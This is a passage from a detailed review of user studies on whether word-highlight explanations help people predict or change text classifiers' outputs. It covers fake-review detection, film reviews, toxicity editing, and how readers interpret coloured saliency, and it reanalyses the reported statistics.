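Practice may also have raised scores in the second round. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but in the forward test participants had also studied the 16 examples a second time and were guessing the same items again. No group went through both rounds without explanations. On tabular data, scores rose by an average of 2.9 points with the four methods other than LIME. If all of that was practice, LIME's contribution would be about 8 points rather than 11. Tiredness could instead have lowered second-round scores.

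Hase and Bansal did consider the related problem that people who score badly in the first round through bad luck tend to improve anyway. They found that the largest gains came from groups whose first scores were above average or only slightly below it, so this effect probably doesn't explain the main results.

### Forty examples instead of sixteen

Perhaps 16 explained examples are too few to learn from. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 40 explained film reviews each, then asked them to predict a classifier's output on 20 new reviews without explanations. The classifier was right on 93.5% of ordinary reviews but wrong on half of the reviews used in the experiment.

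One group of workers saw words chosen by attention, another saw words chosen by LIME, and a third saw words chosen at random. Pruthi and colleagues chose attention because it had been among the best methods for training machine students. They chose LIME because it was popular, even though it had done poorly at the same task.

| Words shown during learning | Correct predictions on new reviews |
|---|---|
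| Random | 75% |
| Attention | 69% |
| LIME | 68% |

Random words scored highest, but none of the differences are statistically significant (p = 0.35 for random words against LIME, 0.14 for random words against attention, and 0.87 for LIME against attention).

If these come from ordinary t-tests on groups of ten, the approximate confidence interval for the effect of LIME compared with random words is −22 to +8 points, and for attention it is −14 to +2. So the experiment gives little evidence about whether the explanations did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, especially for attention.

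How many workers would such an experiment need? To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, the number in each group should be about

n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where σ² is the variance of one worker's score. Someone who predicts each review correctly with probability 0.7 will have a score on 20 reviews that varies by chance, with σ² = 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105. To detect a difference of 5 points, each group then needs about 66 workers. If workers also differ in ability, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the number rises to about 129. Groups of ten can reliably detect only differences of 13 points or more, even when everyone is equally able.

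The 75% accuracy with random words is higher than the 50% workers would have scored by judging every review correctly. Either the workers learned from seeing the classifier's outputs on 40 reviews, or they often misjudged the same reviews as the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues didn't test workers before the learning phase, so we can't tell which.

They suspect that people find it hard to understand a model from a few fixed examples, and that preconceptions about the task may interfere. They suggest letting people query the model with their own inputs, much as Arora and colleagues' participants could by editing hotel reviews.

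### Predicting detectors of machine-written text

No study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have repeated either of these film-review experiments with people, presumably partly because of cost. Poché and colleagues note that human studies are difficult to scale and that recent work has replaced the participants with language models. Other studies have used people but changed the design. For example, Sun and colleagues left the explanations visible during the test.

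Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) came closest to a replication in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They kept the four stages of the forward test but used three classifiers that detect whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Thirty-six people with a background in computer science each worked with one detector and one explanation method.

Schoenegger and colleagues also tried to make the learning easier. They paired each of the 18 explained documents with a test document that had a similar explanation, rather than choosing documents at random. A participant who learned which words mattered in the first document would then have a better chance of applying that knowledge to the second.

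| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −9.7 | 0.006 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.5 | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +2.3 | 0.551 |

People who saw LIME's explanations became worse at predicting all three detectors, with accuracy falling by 7 to 11 points. The p-value is probably too small, though, because the significance test treats every answer as independent, and each person seems to have given several. The percentages are consistent with 216 answers per method, or 18 from each of 12 people.

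The explanations may have been the problem. When Schoenegger and colleagues ran LIME five times on the same document, the average agreement between scores was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For SHAP, it was 0.70. The researchers used 500 or 1,000 samples per explanation, far fewer than the 5,000 that LIME often uses. Participants who looked for patterns in unstable highlights could easily have learned rules that the detectors didn't follow. If so, the result is a warning about poorly estimated explanations and weaker evidence about LIME with more samples.

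Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each method's explanations would help them predict the detector. LIME averaged 3.31, SHAP 2.84 and Anchor 2.51. This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's that ratings can mislead, because LIME was rated highest but was the method that reduced accuracy.

Verbal explanations also raised confidence much more than accuracy in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* When 28 people predicted a language model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

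One weakness of the detector experiment is that Schoenegger and colleagues balanced the detectors' outputs but apparently not their mistakes. The most accurate detector was right on 99% of documents, so anyone who could recognise ChatGPT's style could predict its outputs well without understanding how it worked. This may help explain why people's predictions were already around 70% to 75% accurate before they saw the explanations. It also suggests that explanations could do harm in another way, by persuading people to abandon their own judgement when it was already predicting the detector well.

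### Surprising edits

The experiments so far used fixed examples, but *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) also let people test their own edits. The 13 participants were graduate students with experience of model explanations. The classifier judged whether two questions were duplicates. For each pair, participants saw the classifier's output and SHAP scores for the words. They could then try up to ten edits and see how the output changed. After that, they predicted the output for six further edits.

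Two of these six were edits that a program had selected because they should be surprising to someone who relied on the SHAP scores. For each word t, the program calculated

surprise(t) = D(t) − s(t)

where s(t) is the word's SHAP score and D(t) is roughly the average change in the classifier's probability over many edits to that word. If an edit changed several words, each received an equal share of the change. A large positive value means that the word matters more than its score suggests, and a large negative value means that it matters less. The program then picked an extreme example of each kind.

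In one case, the classifier was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicate questions. SHAP gave "friend" a low score, yet replacing it with "woman" in the second question flipped the output. The words "in depression" had high scores, but replacing them with "suicidal" made no difference.

Participants guessed wrong on 45% of the surprising edits, give or take 6 points, which is only slightly better than chance. They made fewer mistakes on randomly chosen edits, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often SHAP misleads people in general. The experiment had no condition without SHAP, so it can't show whether the scores helped, harmed or made no difference. Even with SHAP scores and an average of about six edits of their own per example, experienced participants still couldn't predict how the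 classifier would respond to some small, mostly natural-sounding edits.

How participants used their edits may partly explain this. They changed words with SHAP scores in the top 15% in 84% of their edits, so they learned little about other words. The scores drew their attention to words such as "depression" and away from words such as "friend", where the classifier's behaviour was harder to guess.

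Even direct experience with a word didn't always lead to correct predictions. One participant replaced "help" with "play with" in the depression example, and the output changed to "not duplicates". When the test later replaced "help" with "find", the participant expected the same result, but the classifier still labeled the questions duplicates.

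## Editing reviews to change the prediction

Arora and colleagues asked participants to read a hotel review and guess whether a classifier had labelled it genuine or fake. Participants then edited the review to make the classifier less confident in its label. None of the explanations clearly improved participants' guesses, but one more than doubled how often their edits flipped the prediction on new reviews.

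### Why fake hotel reviews

The reviews come from a collection begun by Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took 400 five-star reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to write 400 fake ones. The workers had to imagine they worked in the hotel's marketing department and their boss wanted a realistic, positive review. The version Arora and colleagues used has 1,600 reviews, including negative ones.

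People are bad at spotting the fake reviews. Three student volunteers who judged 160 of the original reviews got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right, and only the first did significantly better than chance. All three labelled more reviews truthful than fake, and one labelled fewer than 12% fake, although half were. Arora and colleagues put human accuracy at about 60%, which is closer to the best judge's score than to the three judges' average of 57%. The team's logistic regression classifier was right on 87.8% of reviews and its BERT classifier on 89.8%.

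This gap limits how much people can rely on their own knowledge of the task to predict the classifier. Arora and colleagues add that people have no preconceptions about the task that might interfere. That seems a little optimistic, since all three judges were clearly biased towards believing what they read.

The classifiers also rely on patterns that most readers wouldn't think of. For example, fake reviews may tend to mention the writer's family instead of details about the hotel. Highlights can draw attention to such patterns. In Lai and Tan's experiment with the same collection, one participant noticed in the training examples that the review that used "my" and "I" the most was deceptive, and looked for the same pattern in other reviews. However, that participant was trying to identify fake reviews, not to predict or manipulate a classifier.

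### A ninety-minute session

Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. This alternation was meant to help participants remember what they had learned, which Hase and Bansal's participants had found hard.

For each training review, participants first guessed the classifier's prediction. They then saw the actual prediction, the classifier's confidence and, except in the control groups, the highlighted words. They had up to three minutes to edit the text. The prediction, confidence and any highlights updated a few seconds after each change, and the task ended early if the prediction flipped.

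Test reviews worked the same way but without highlights. The control groups are especially important here because the output and confidence still updated live, so participants could make progress by trial and error even if they had learned nothing from the explanations.

Two scores measured the edits. One was the share of reviews on which the participant flipped the prediction. The other was the drop in confidence. If ŷ is the class that the classifier predicted for the original review x, and x′ is the edited review, then

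confidence drop = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x′)

A small drop in the classifier's confidence can be real progress toward changing its prediction. One review begins "Don't stay here! My family and I stayed here for a weekend trip", with "My" and "family" highlighted. An edit lowered the classifier's confidence that the review was fake from 98.1% to 96.8%. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), this is a drop from 3.94 to 3.41. The prediction flips at zero, so the edit covered about 14% of the distance while lowering confidence by only 1.3 percentage points.

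The rules allowed participants to paraphrase a review and to remove or alter irrelevant details, but not to change the experience it conveyed. Arora and colleagues discarded submissions if participants had deleted half of the original words, or if the number of word changes exceeded 90% of the review's length. They then read the remaining edits and rejected any that broke the rules.

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who passed a short trial with two reviews. The trial screened out people who guessed within five seconds, skipped the editing or made ungrammatical changes. Those who continued earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flip. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts, compared with 16 or 40 in the earlier learning experiments.

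Seven groups of 25 people took part, and 173 participants remained after two were disqualified. Two groups worked with the logistic regression model, one without explanations and one with highlights based on the model's own word weights. Of the five groups that worked with BERT, one saw no explanations, one saw LIME, one saw integrated gradients, and two each saw a different explanation based on a simpler "student" model.

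Within each group, participants belonged to one of five cohorts. Everyone had the same training reviews, but each cohort had its own test reviews, so the results don't depend on a single set of ten. A mixed-effects regression then estimated the effect of each explanation:

y = β₀ + β_treatment × x_treatment + α_cohort × x_cohort

Here y is one of the three scores (correct guesses, flips or confidence drop). The variable x_treatment is 1 for people who received a given explanation and 0 for the control group, so β_treatment is the effect of that explanation. The term α_cohort allows for differences between cohorts, since some may have had harder reviews than others. The regression treats these differences as random variation, which makes it a mixed-effects model.

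### Guesses and edits

The table gives the average for each group. The averages for correct guesses cover both phases, because participants always guessed before they saw an explanation of the review.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Flips, training | Flips, test | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
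| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's word weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's word weights and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

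None of the differences in guessing accuracy are statistically significant. The two control groups were right 53.1% and 57.1% of the time, about what people could achieve by judging for themselves whether each review was fake. They had apparently learned little about predicting the classifier from trying out 225 texts.

These results limit the possible benefit more tightly than Hase and Bansal's do. For LIME, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on guessing runs from −5.5 to +5.4 points, about half as wide as the interval in their experiment on text. Even for the student's word weights, which had the highest average, the interval excludes a gain of more than 8.8 points. But the averages include guesses from early in the session, before participants had seen many explanations, so they would understate a benefit that appeared only towards the end.

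Arora and colleagues regard this as a stronger negative result than earlier ones, partly because participants could test their ideas on the model. The result also held for logistic regression, where the highlights showed the model's true weights. This supports Lipton's point that even a linear model is hard to simulate if it has too many word weights to add up.

The editing scores varied much more. The next table shows each explanation's estimated effect on the test reviews relative to no explanation, with 95% confidence intervals. The estimates differ slightly from the raw averages because they are adjusted for cohort.

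| Explanation | Effect on flips, in points | Effect on confidence drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression's word weights | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| LIME | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| Integrated gradients | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| Student's word weights | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| Student's word weights and cue words | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

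LIME didn't help at any point, even while people could see the highlights. Integrated gradients raised flips by about 9 points during training, but the benefit disappeared on the test reviews. The training result could easily be a false positive, because its interval starts at 0.6 and it is one of 25 comparisons (five explanations and five outcomes).

The logistic regression groups are the clearest example of an explanation that helped people while they could see it but evidently taught them little they could use on other reviews. When highlights showed the true weights, participants flipped the model's prediction on 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. After the highlights were removed, they flipped 16%, almost the same as the control group's 15%.

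Arora and colleagues recommend the confidence drop partly because it is a finer measure than guessing. For BERT, it adds little information beyond the flip rate. In each of the ten BERT averages, the confidence drop is between 70% and 79% of the flip rate. We'd expect this if most edits barely changed BERT's confidence until one flipped the prediction and changed the confidence a lot. The two scores therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations of the same result.

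### A discrepancy in the linear model's result

Arora and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the statistical significance of its logistic regression result. According to the text, people who had seen the word weights lowered the model's confidence on test reviews by 3.0 points more than the control group did (p < 0.05). In the table, the effect is 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and is marked p < 0.1.

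This interval includes zero, which is inconsistent with p < 0.05, and it implies a p-value of about 0.07. The text's claim may come from comparing the raw averages without adjusting for cohorts. The separate intervals for those averages would give a p-value of about 0.02. The version that Arora and colleagues posted in August 2022 still has the discrepancy, and the abstract in the conference proceedings reports the improvement without qualification.

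It seems safer to treat this result as suggestive. Even if the benefit is real, it is small, since the number of predictions people flipped hardly changed.

### Forty words from a simpler model

BERT has no list of word weights to show people, so Arora and colleagues trained a linear student model to imitate it. They downloaded about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, ran BERT on them, and used its outputs as the training labels, so they didn't need to know which of these reviews were fake.

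The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BERT labelled a review genuine. Real guests presumably wrote most TripAdvisor reviews. If BERT labelled 80% of the downloaded reviews genuine, a student that always answered "genuine" would agree with it 80% of the time.

Both groups with student-based explanations saw words in each review highlighted according to the student's weights. During training, one group also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for "genuine" and the 20 with the largest weights for "fake".

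People who had seen the highlights and the list flipped 31.6% of BERT's predictions on test reviews, compared with 12.4% in the control group. Their edits lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2. The effect on flips is very unlikely to be a false positive, because the estimate is more than four times its standard error. The regression has no term for individual participants, each of whom edited ten test reviews, so its intervals may be too narrow. But the separate intervals for the two groups' averages seem to allow for more variation, and combining them still gives an improvement of 19 points in the flip rate, give or take about 10.

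The list probably helped. The group that saw the highlights without the list flipped 21.3% of predictions, about halfway between the other two groups. Combining the groups' intervals in the same way, we estimate that adding the list raised flips by 10.3 points, give or take 10.6, and the confidence drop by 8.7 points, give or take 5.2.

The evidence for the student's highlights alone is weaker. Arora and colleagues write that these highlights helped people lower BERT's confidence in both phases, but both intervals for the test reviews include zero. It's also unclear whether the highlights were better than integrated gradients, because the difference in flips on test reviews was 7.7 points, with an uncertainty of about 8 points.

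No group saw the list without highlights, or the list with LIME. We therefore can't tell whether the student's highlights helped people who already had the list, or whether the same 40 words would have been just as useful to people who saw LIME.

A list is likely to help with editing because, unlike highlights, it gives people words to insert. It also stayed the same throughout the session, while the highlights changed with every review and edit. By the last test review, participants had seen the same 40 words next to 20 different reviews, so some of the list's advantage over LIME may be that a fixed list is easier to remember. Workers at home, who earned a bonus for every flip, could also have written the words down.

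### Which words people changed

To check whether participants paid attention to the highlights, Arora and colleagues counted edits to the 20% of words highlighted most strongly. If participants had chosen words at random, about 20% of their edits would have fallen on these words.

| Explanation | First deletions | First substitutions | All deletions | All substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression's word weights | 48.5% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 41.8% |
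| LIME | 56.8% | 67.2% | 39.2% | 49.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 50.8% | 32.4% | 45.9% |
| Student's word weights | 42.5% | 47.1% | 33.9% | 42.4% |

People followed LIME's highlights at least as closely as the other highlights, and two-thirds of their first substitutions changed a word LIME had strongly highlighted. But editing these words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student's weights. LIME therefore seems to have failed because of the words it picked, or what people could do with them, rather than because people ignored its highlights.

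The 20% benchmark probably exaggerates the highlights' influence, because people don't edit at random. The rules steered them away from opinions about the hotel and towards details such as "My husband and I". If the highlights often marked those words, people might have changed them anyway. A better benchmark would be how often the control group edited the words that the explanation would have highlighted.

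The cue words appeared in about one in five edits. During training, 17.1% of insertions and 21.2% of deletions included one. On the test reviews, when the list was no longer visible, the figures were 18.2% and 23.7%. People remembered at least some of the words, although a few of these edits must have included one by chance.

A related experiment found much less evidence that people followed highlights. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers to change the output of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 170 film reviews. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any. They saw live feedback and highlights. The highlights showed how much replacing a word with an unknown one changed RoBERTa's confidence.

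Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, later analysed these edits. The correlation between how strongly a word was highlighted and how early workers replaced it was only −0.05. Workers were more likely to flip the prediction if they had replaced strongly highlighted words, but this correlation was modest, at 0.26. They could switch the highlights off, and the researchers can't be certain that anyone used them.

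These findings don't necessarily conflict. The correlation concerns the order in which people replaced words, and they could have replaced mostly highlighted words without starting with the strongest. The task may matter too, since people already have ideas about which words are important in a film review but have little except the highlights to guide them when editing a possibly fake hotel review.

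### Edits that keep the meaning

In the film-review experiment, workers flipped 48.8% of the predictions, but independent readers thought that only 58% of the flipped reviews still expressed the original opinion. Workers therefore flipped the prediction while keeping the opinion on only about 28% of reviews. When they didn't have to preserve the meaning or grammar, they flipped 86% of the predictions. The experiment had no group without highlights, so we can't tell whether the highlights contributed to these results.

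Arora and colleagues checked the edits themselves instead of asking independent readers. They would probably have caught an edit that turned a complaint into praise, but subtler changes are harder to judge. If the cue words led people to make such changes more often, some of the 31.6% might fail a stricter check. Some of the control group's edits might fail too, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

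Highlights can also help people get the prediction they want without fixing the problem the classifier is meant to detect. In *RECAST*, Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) built a tool for people whose online comments a BERT classifier has flagged as toxic. It underlines words according to the model's attention, suggests replacements, and shows a toxicity score that updates as people type. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four others with the tool.

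The classifier still flagged 9.9% of the comments edited in the ordinary editor, but only 2.4% of those edited with the tool. However, the 1,458 other workers who rated the edited comments generally found the ones from the tool more toxic. The two sets of edits preserved the original meaning equally often, about 60% of the time. People using the tool seem to have replaced the words that led the classifier to flag the comments but left much of the hostility.

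Wright and colleagues' experiment can't show how much the underlined words contributed, because the ordinary editor also lacked the live score and suggested replacements. Arora and colleagues' control groups did have live feedback, so their comparison is more informative about explanations. Wright and colleagues' participants always used the ordinary editor first, so practice may have helped them when they used the tool. The tool stayed in view while they edited, so the experiment didn't test what they could do without it.

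Some participants did learn something about the classifier. Several said that it reacted to individual words rather than to the meaning of a comment. One participant tested this with an affectionate sentence containing a strong swear word, which scored 100% for toxicity, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2%.

No study up to 2026 appears to have repeated Arora and colleagues' test with other classifiers or explanations. One likely reason is that each participant needed 90 minutes and the researchers had to check the edits by hand. According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, researchers have turned to language models to generate altered texts because writing them by hand is expensive. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), a classifier sorted textbook passages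 into history and computer science and highlighted its top five words. Some participants then corrected the highlighted words rather than editing the text. This can show how giving feedback affects trust, but not whether people can change a prediction.

### Understanding or a word list?

Arora and colleagues argue that people can know enough to edit a text without being able to guess the output, so flipping a third of BERT's predictions may not mean that people understood BERT. The arithmetic of a linear model supports their argument. Suppose the word weights in a 120-word review add up to +2 in favour of "fake", and "my" contributes +0.5. Someone who knows only the weight of "my" can predict that replacing it with a neutral word will lower the score by 0.5, which in this case reduces the probability of "fake" from 88% to 82%. But to guess whether the total is positive or negative, they would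 need to know roughly what the other 119 words contribute.

Unlike the other explanations, the cue words taught people something they could still use on new reviews after the explanation was gone. If only about one in five edits included a cue word, the edits without one may have improved too. Perhaps people noticed that several of the words had something in common and looked for similar ones, which would be much better evidence of understanding than repeating words from the list. But the edits with cue words may account for nearly all of the improvement. To find out, we would need to know how much each kind of edit lowered BERT's confidence.

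However, flipping a prediction doesn't require much insight. TextFooler, one of the programs that Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues compared with their workers, ranks the words in a text by importance and replaces them with similar ones until the prediction changes. It changed the prediction for 99.4% of the same film reviews, and in 93% of those cases readers thought the opinion was unchanged. TextFooler does this by searching, without understanding the classifier. People who have a list of words likely to affect the prediction and a live confidence score can search in much the same way.

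The guessing scores also suggest that the people who saw the cue words lacked a good general sense of what made BERT call a review fake. They were the best editors, but they predicted BERT's output correctly only 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than the control group. A good general sense should have helped them at least a little. Most reviews may contain too few of the 40 words to predict the output, which would be easy to check by measuring how often a model that uses only those words agrees with BERT.

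Understanding a classifier may also include knowing why a word matters. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words whose effect seems backwards. In their logistic regression models of Amazon product reviews, "fit" is evidence that a review of a car part is negative, because customers take a good fit for granted and mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

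They gave 300 people different kinds of information about such words. A pie chart of how often a word appeared in positive and negative reviews was enough for people to say which class the word supported. But people who saw only the chart didn't find it understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Example reviews and common phrases helped them explain why the word was predictive. People in a study of explanations for fake-review detection, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), wanted similar help. Most disliked highlighted words, and one asked for a short note beside the highlights about why they were relevant.

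A linear model gives "fit" the same weight whether or not the customer is complaining. With BERT, a word that usually counts towards "fake" may have no effect in a particular sentence. Someone who knows only the list will then be wrong about that word's effect, but with live feedback they can try another word.

To test understanding more fairly, researchers could turn off the feedback and ask people to predict each edit's effect before making it. Wu and colleagues' test on unseen edits came close to this. Researchers could also include words related to the cue words but not on the list, to see whether people had learned a pattern or memorised the examples.

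The word list is enough for some purposes. For example, a hotel guest whose honest review BERT has labelled fake mainly needs to know what to change. But the operators of a website that runs BERT need to predict which honest reviews it will label fake, and the cue words gave people no detectable help with that.

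## How readers interpret highlighted words

Even if a method scores every word correctly, readers still have to interpret the colours. They might assume that the model ignored a pale word, or that a full stop can't have mattered however dark its highlight is. Researchers have studied these interpretations by asking people to rate, explain or compare highlights, but none of these experiments measured how accurately people could predict a classifier. The experiments can therefore suggest why correct scores might not help people make those predictions, but they can't establish that misinterpretation is the cause.

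### Rating a coloured word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short sentences from online reviews. Each word had a red background, and a deeper red meant the word was more important to a sentiment classifier. For one word in each sentence, workers answered "How important (1-7) do you think the word [...] was to the model?"

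In fact, the colours were random and differed for every worker. If long words received higher ratings, the reason couldn't be that a real classifier had relied on long words. No rating is correct for a given shade of red, so Schuff and colleagues didn't count errors. They tested whether anything other than the colour affected the 7,500 ratings, using a model of the form

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the worker and the sentence

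Each f is a curve fitted to the data, and a set of cut-offs converts the total into a rating from 1 to 7.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose during the session. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning received higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. Workers also judged a colour relative to the others in the sentence. One worker gave "Best" a 2 because it was a lighter pink than the words around it.

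These distortions were mostly small. The cut-offs between neighbouring ratings are about 2 units apart on the model's scale. The curve for colour spans more than 10 units, while those for word length, sentence length, sentiment and position in the session each span about 1 unit or less, so changing any one of these four would move a rating by roughly half a point at most. Some combinations had larger effects. Predictions for different pairings of word length and word frequency differed by about 2.5 units, or slightly more than one rating point.

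Not all of these effects are clearly mistakes. Comparing colours within a sentence seems sensible if the reader doesn't know what the darkest possible red looks like. A reader who suspects that highlights are noisy could reasonably believe that "terrific" mattered more to a sentiment classifier than "the" in the same shade. That guess would usually be right, although it would fail for a word like "quentin" in Nguyen's experiment.

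### Which effects recur

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who thought the colours came from a fact-checking system. They ran an English version in which 60 people saw real integrated-gradients scores for a sentiment classifier. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues then used 150 Wikipedia sentences and told 100 workers that the model was separating facts from non-facts. Of these workers, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw SHAP scores for BART, a language model used as the fact-checker.

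The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings. The last column covers only the workers who saw random colours.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German sentences, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
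| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Word's sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Word's position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Apart from colour, only word length had an effect in every experiment. The evidence for an effect of sentiment is weaker, with a p-value of 0.063 in the integrated-gradients experiment. That effect is the clearest statistical sign that people partly report which words they would consider important themselves, instead of answering the question they were asked. This bias would be a particular problem for anyone trying to predict a sentiment classifier that relies on neutral words.

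### The words next door

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. In "headquartered in New York since", for example, a dark "New" might make "York" seem more important, because readers treat "New York" as one unit, or less important by contrast. The researchers counted two adjacent words as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often.

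With random colours, a dark word made a moderately coloured word on its right seem more important if both belonged to the same phrase. Dark neighbours outside the phrase made the rated word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the effect came from the right-hand neighbour within the same phrase. A dark neighbour there made pale words seem more important and moderately coloured words seem less important. Neighbouring words affected readers' judgements in both experiments, but the experiments differed on which neighbour mattered and in which direction. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the SHAP scores of nearby words are related.

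They report test statistics and plots rather than a single effect size. For the random colours, the results were:

| Influence on the rating | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own colour | 580.89 | < 0.0001 |
| Word length | 16.44 | < 0.0001 |
| Left neighbour, different phrase | 1.50 | 0.002 |
| Left neighbour, same phrase | 0.51 | 0.038 |
| Right neighbour, different phrase | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Right neighbour, same phrase | 0.00 | 0.578 |

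F measures the strength of the evidence that an influence exists, not how many points it adds to a rating. By this measure, the evidence is much weaker for neighbours than for word length. Correcting for the four kinds of neighbour tested lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the effect of the left neighbour from a different phrase still passes. The "New York" effect, probably the most intuitive, doesn't. Jacovi and colleagues call their study a "proof of existence", which seems about right.

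They also question whether explanations should score single words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants generally did better with phrases than with single words, but phrases also gave them more context, so this doesn't show that misreading the colours had caused the worse results with single words.

### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the integrated-gradients experiment. One replaced the coloured backgrounds with a bar chart that showed the highest and lowest possible values. Every word had a bar of the same width, so long words took up no more of the chart than short ones.

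The other remedy adjusted the colours to cancel out the expected distortion. Let u(s, x) be the importance that people are likely to perceive in a word with score s and properties x, such as its length and sentiment. The predicted bias is

b = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref)

where x_ref describes a reference word that people should perceive as neither especially important nor especially unimportant. If b is positive, an algorithm makes the word paler, and if b is negative, darker. Since each change alters how the other words rank, the algorithm goes through the sentence many times. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", it made "thanks" paler and everything else darker.

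Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences in each format. These are the p-values for the unwanted influences:

| Influence on the rating | Ordinary colours | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | < 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Position in the session | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | 0.90 | < 0.0001 |
| Word's sentiment | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Colour or bar rank within the sentence | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
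| Word frequency | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Showing the scores as bars removed the effect of word length, as intended, but people still judged each score relative to the others. This is surprising because the bars had a fixed top and bottom.

The case for corrected colours is weaker. Schuff and colleagues credit the correction with stopping ratings from drifting during the session, but in this experiment the drift wasn't significant with ordinary colours either. The correction also replaced one word-length bias with another and made ratings depend on sentence length, perhaps because it overcorrected.

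### Could misread colours explain the failures?

Nobody seems to have tested whether these distortions explain why highlights didn't help people predict a classifier in some experiments. The distortions could contribute, since readers who misjudge which words mattered will presumably learn the wrong lessons about the model, but there are reasons to doubt that they're the main explanation.

Hase and Bansal's version of LIME listed five words with their weights, so participants didn't have to judge importance from shades of colour, but the explanations still had no clear benefit on text. Arora and colleagues' participants saw coloured highlights. Highlights of a linear model's true weights helped them flip its predictions while the highlights were visible, so they could evidently read the colours well enough to use them.

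Even if each colour is only slightly misleading, the distortions might add up, so that someone who studies 20 explained reviews mostly remembers the long or emotional words. Researchers could test this by showing the same attributions to one group as colours and to another as bars, then comparing how well the two groups predict new outputs. If bars removed the word-length effect but didn't change prediction accuracy, that distortion would be an unlikely cause of poor predictions.

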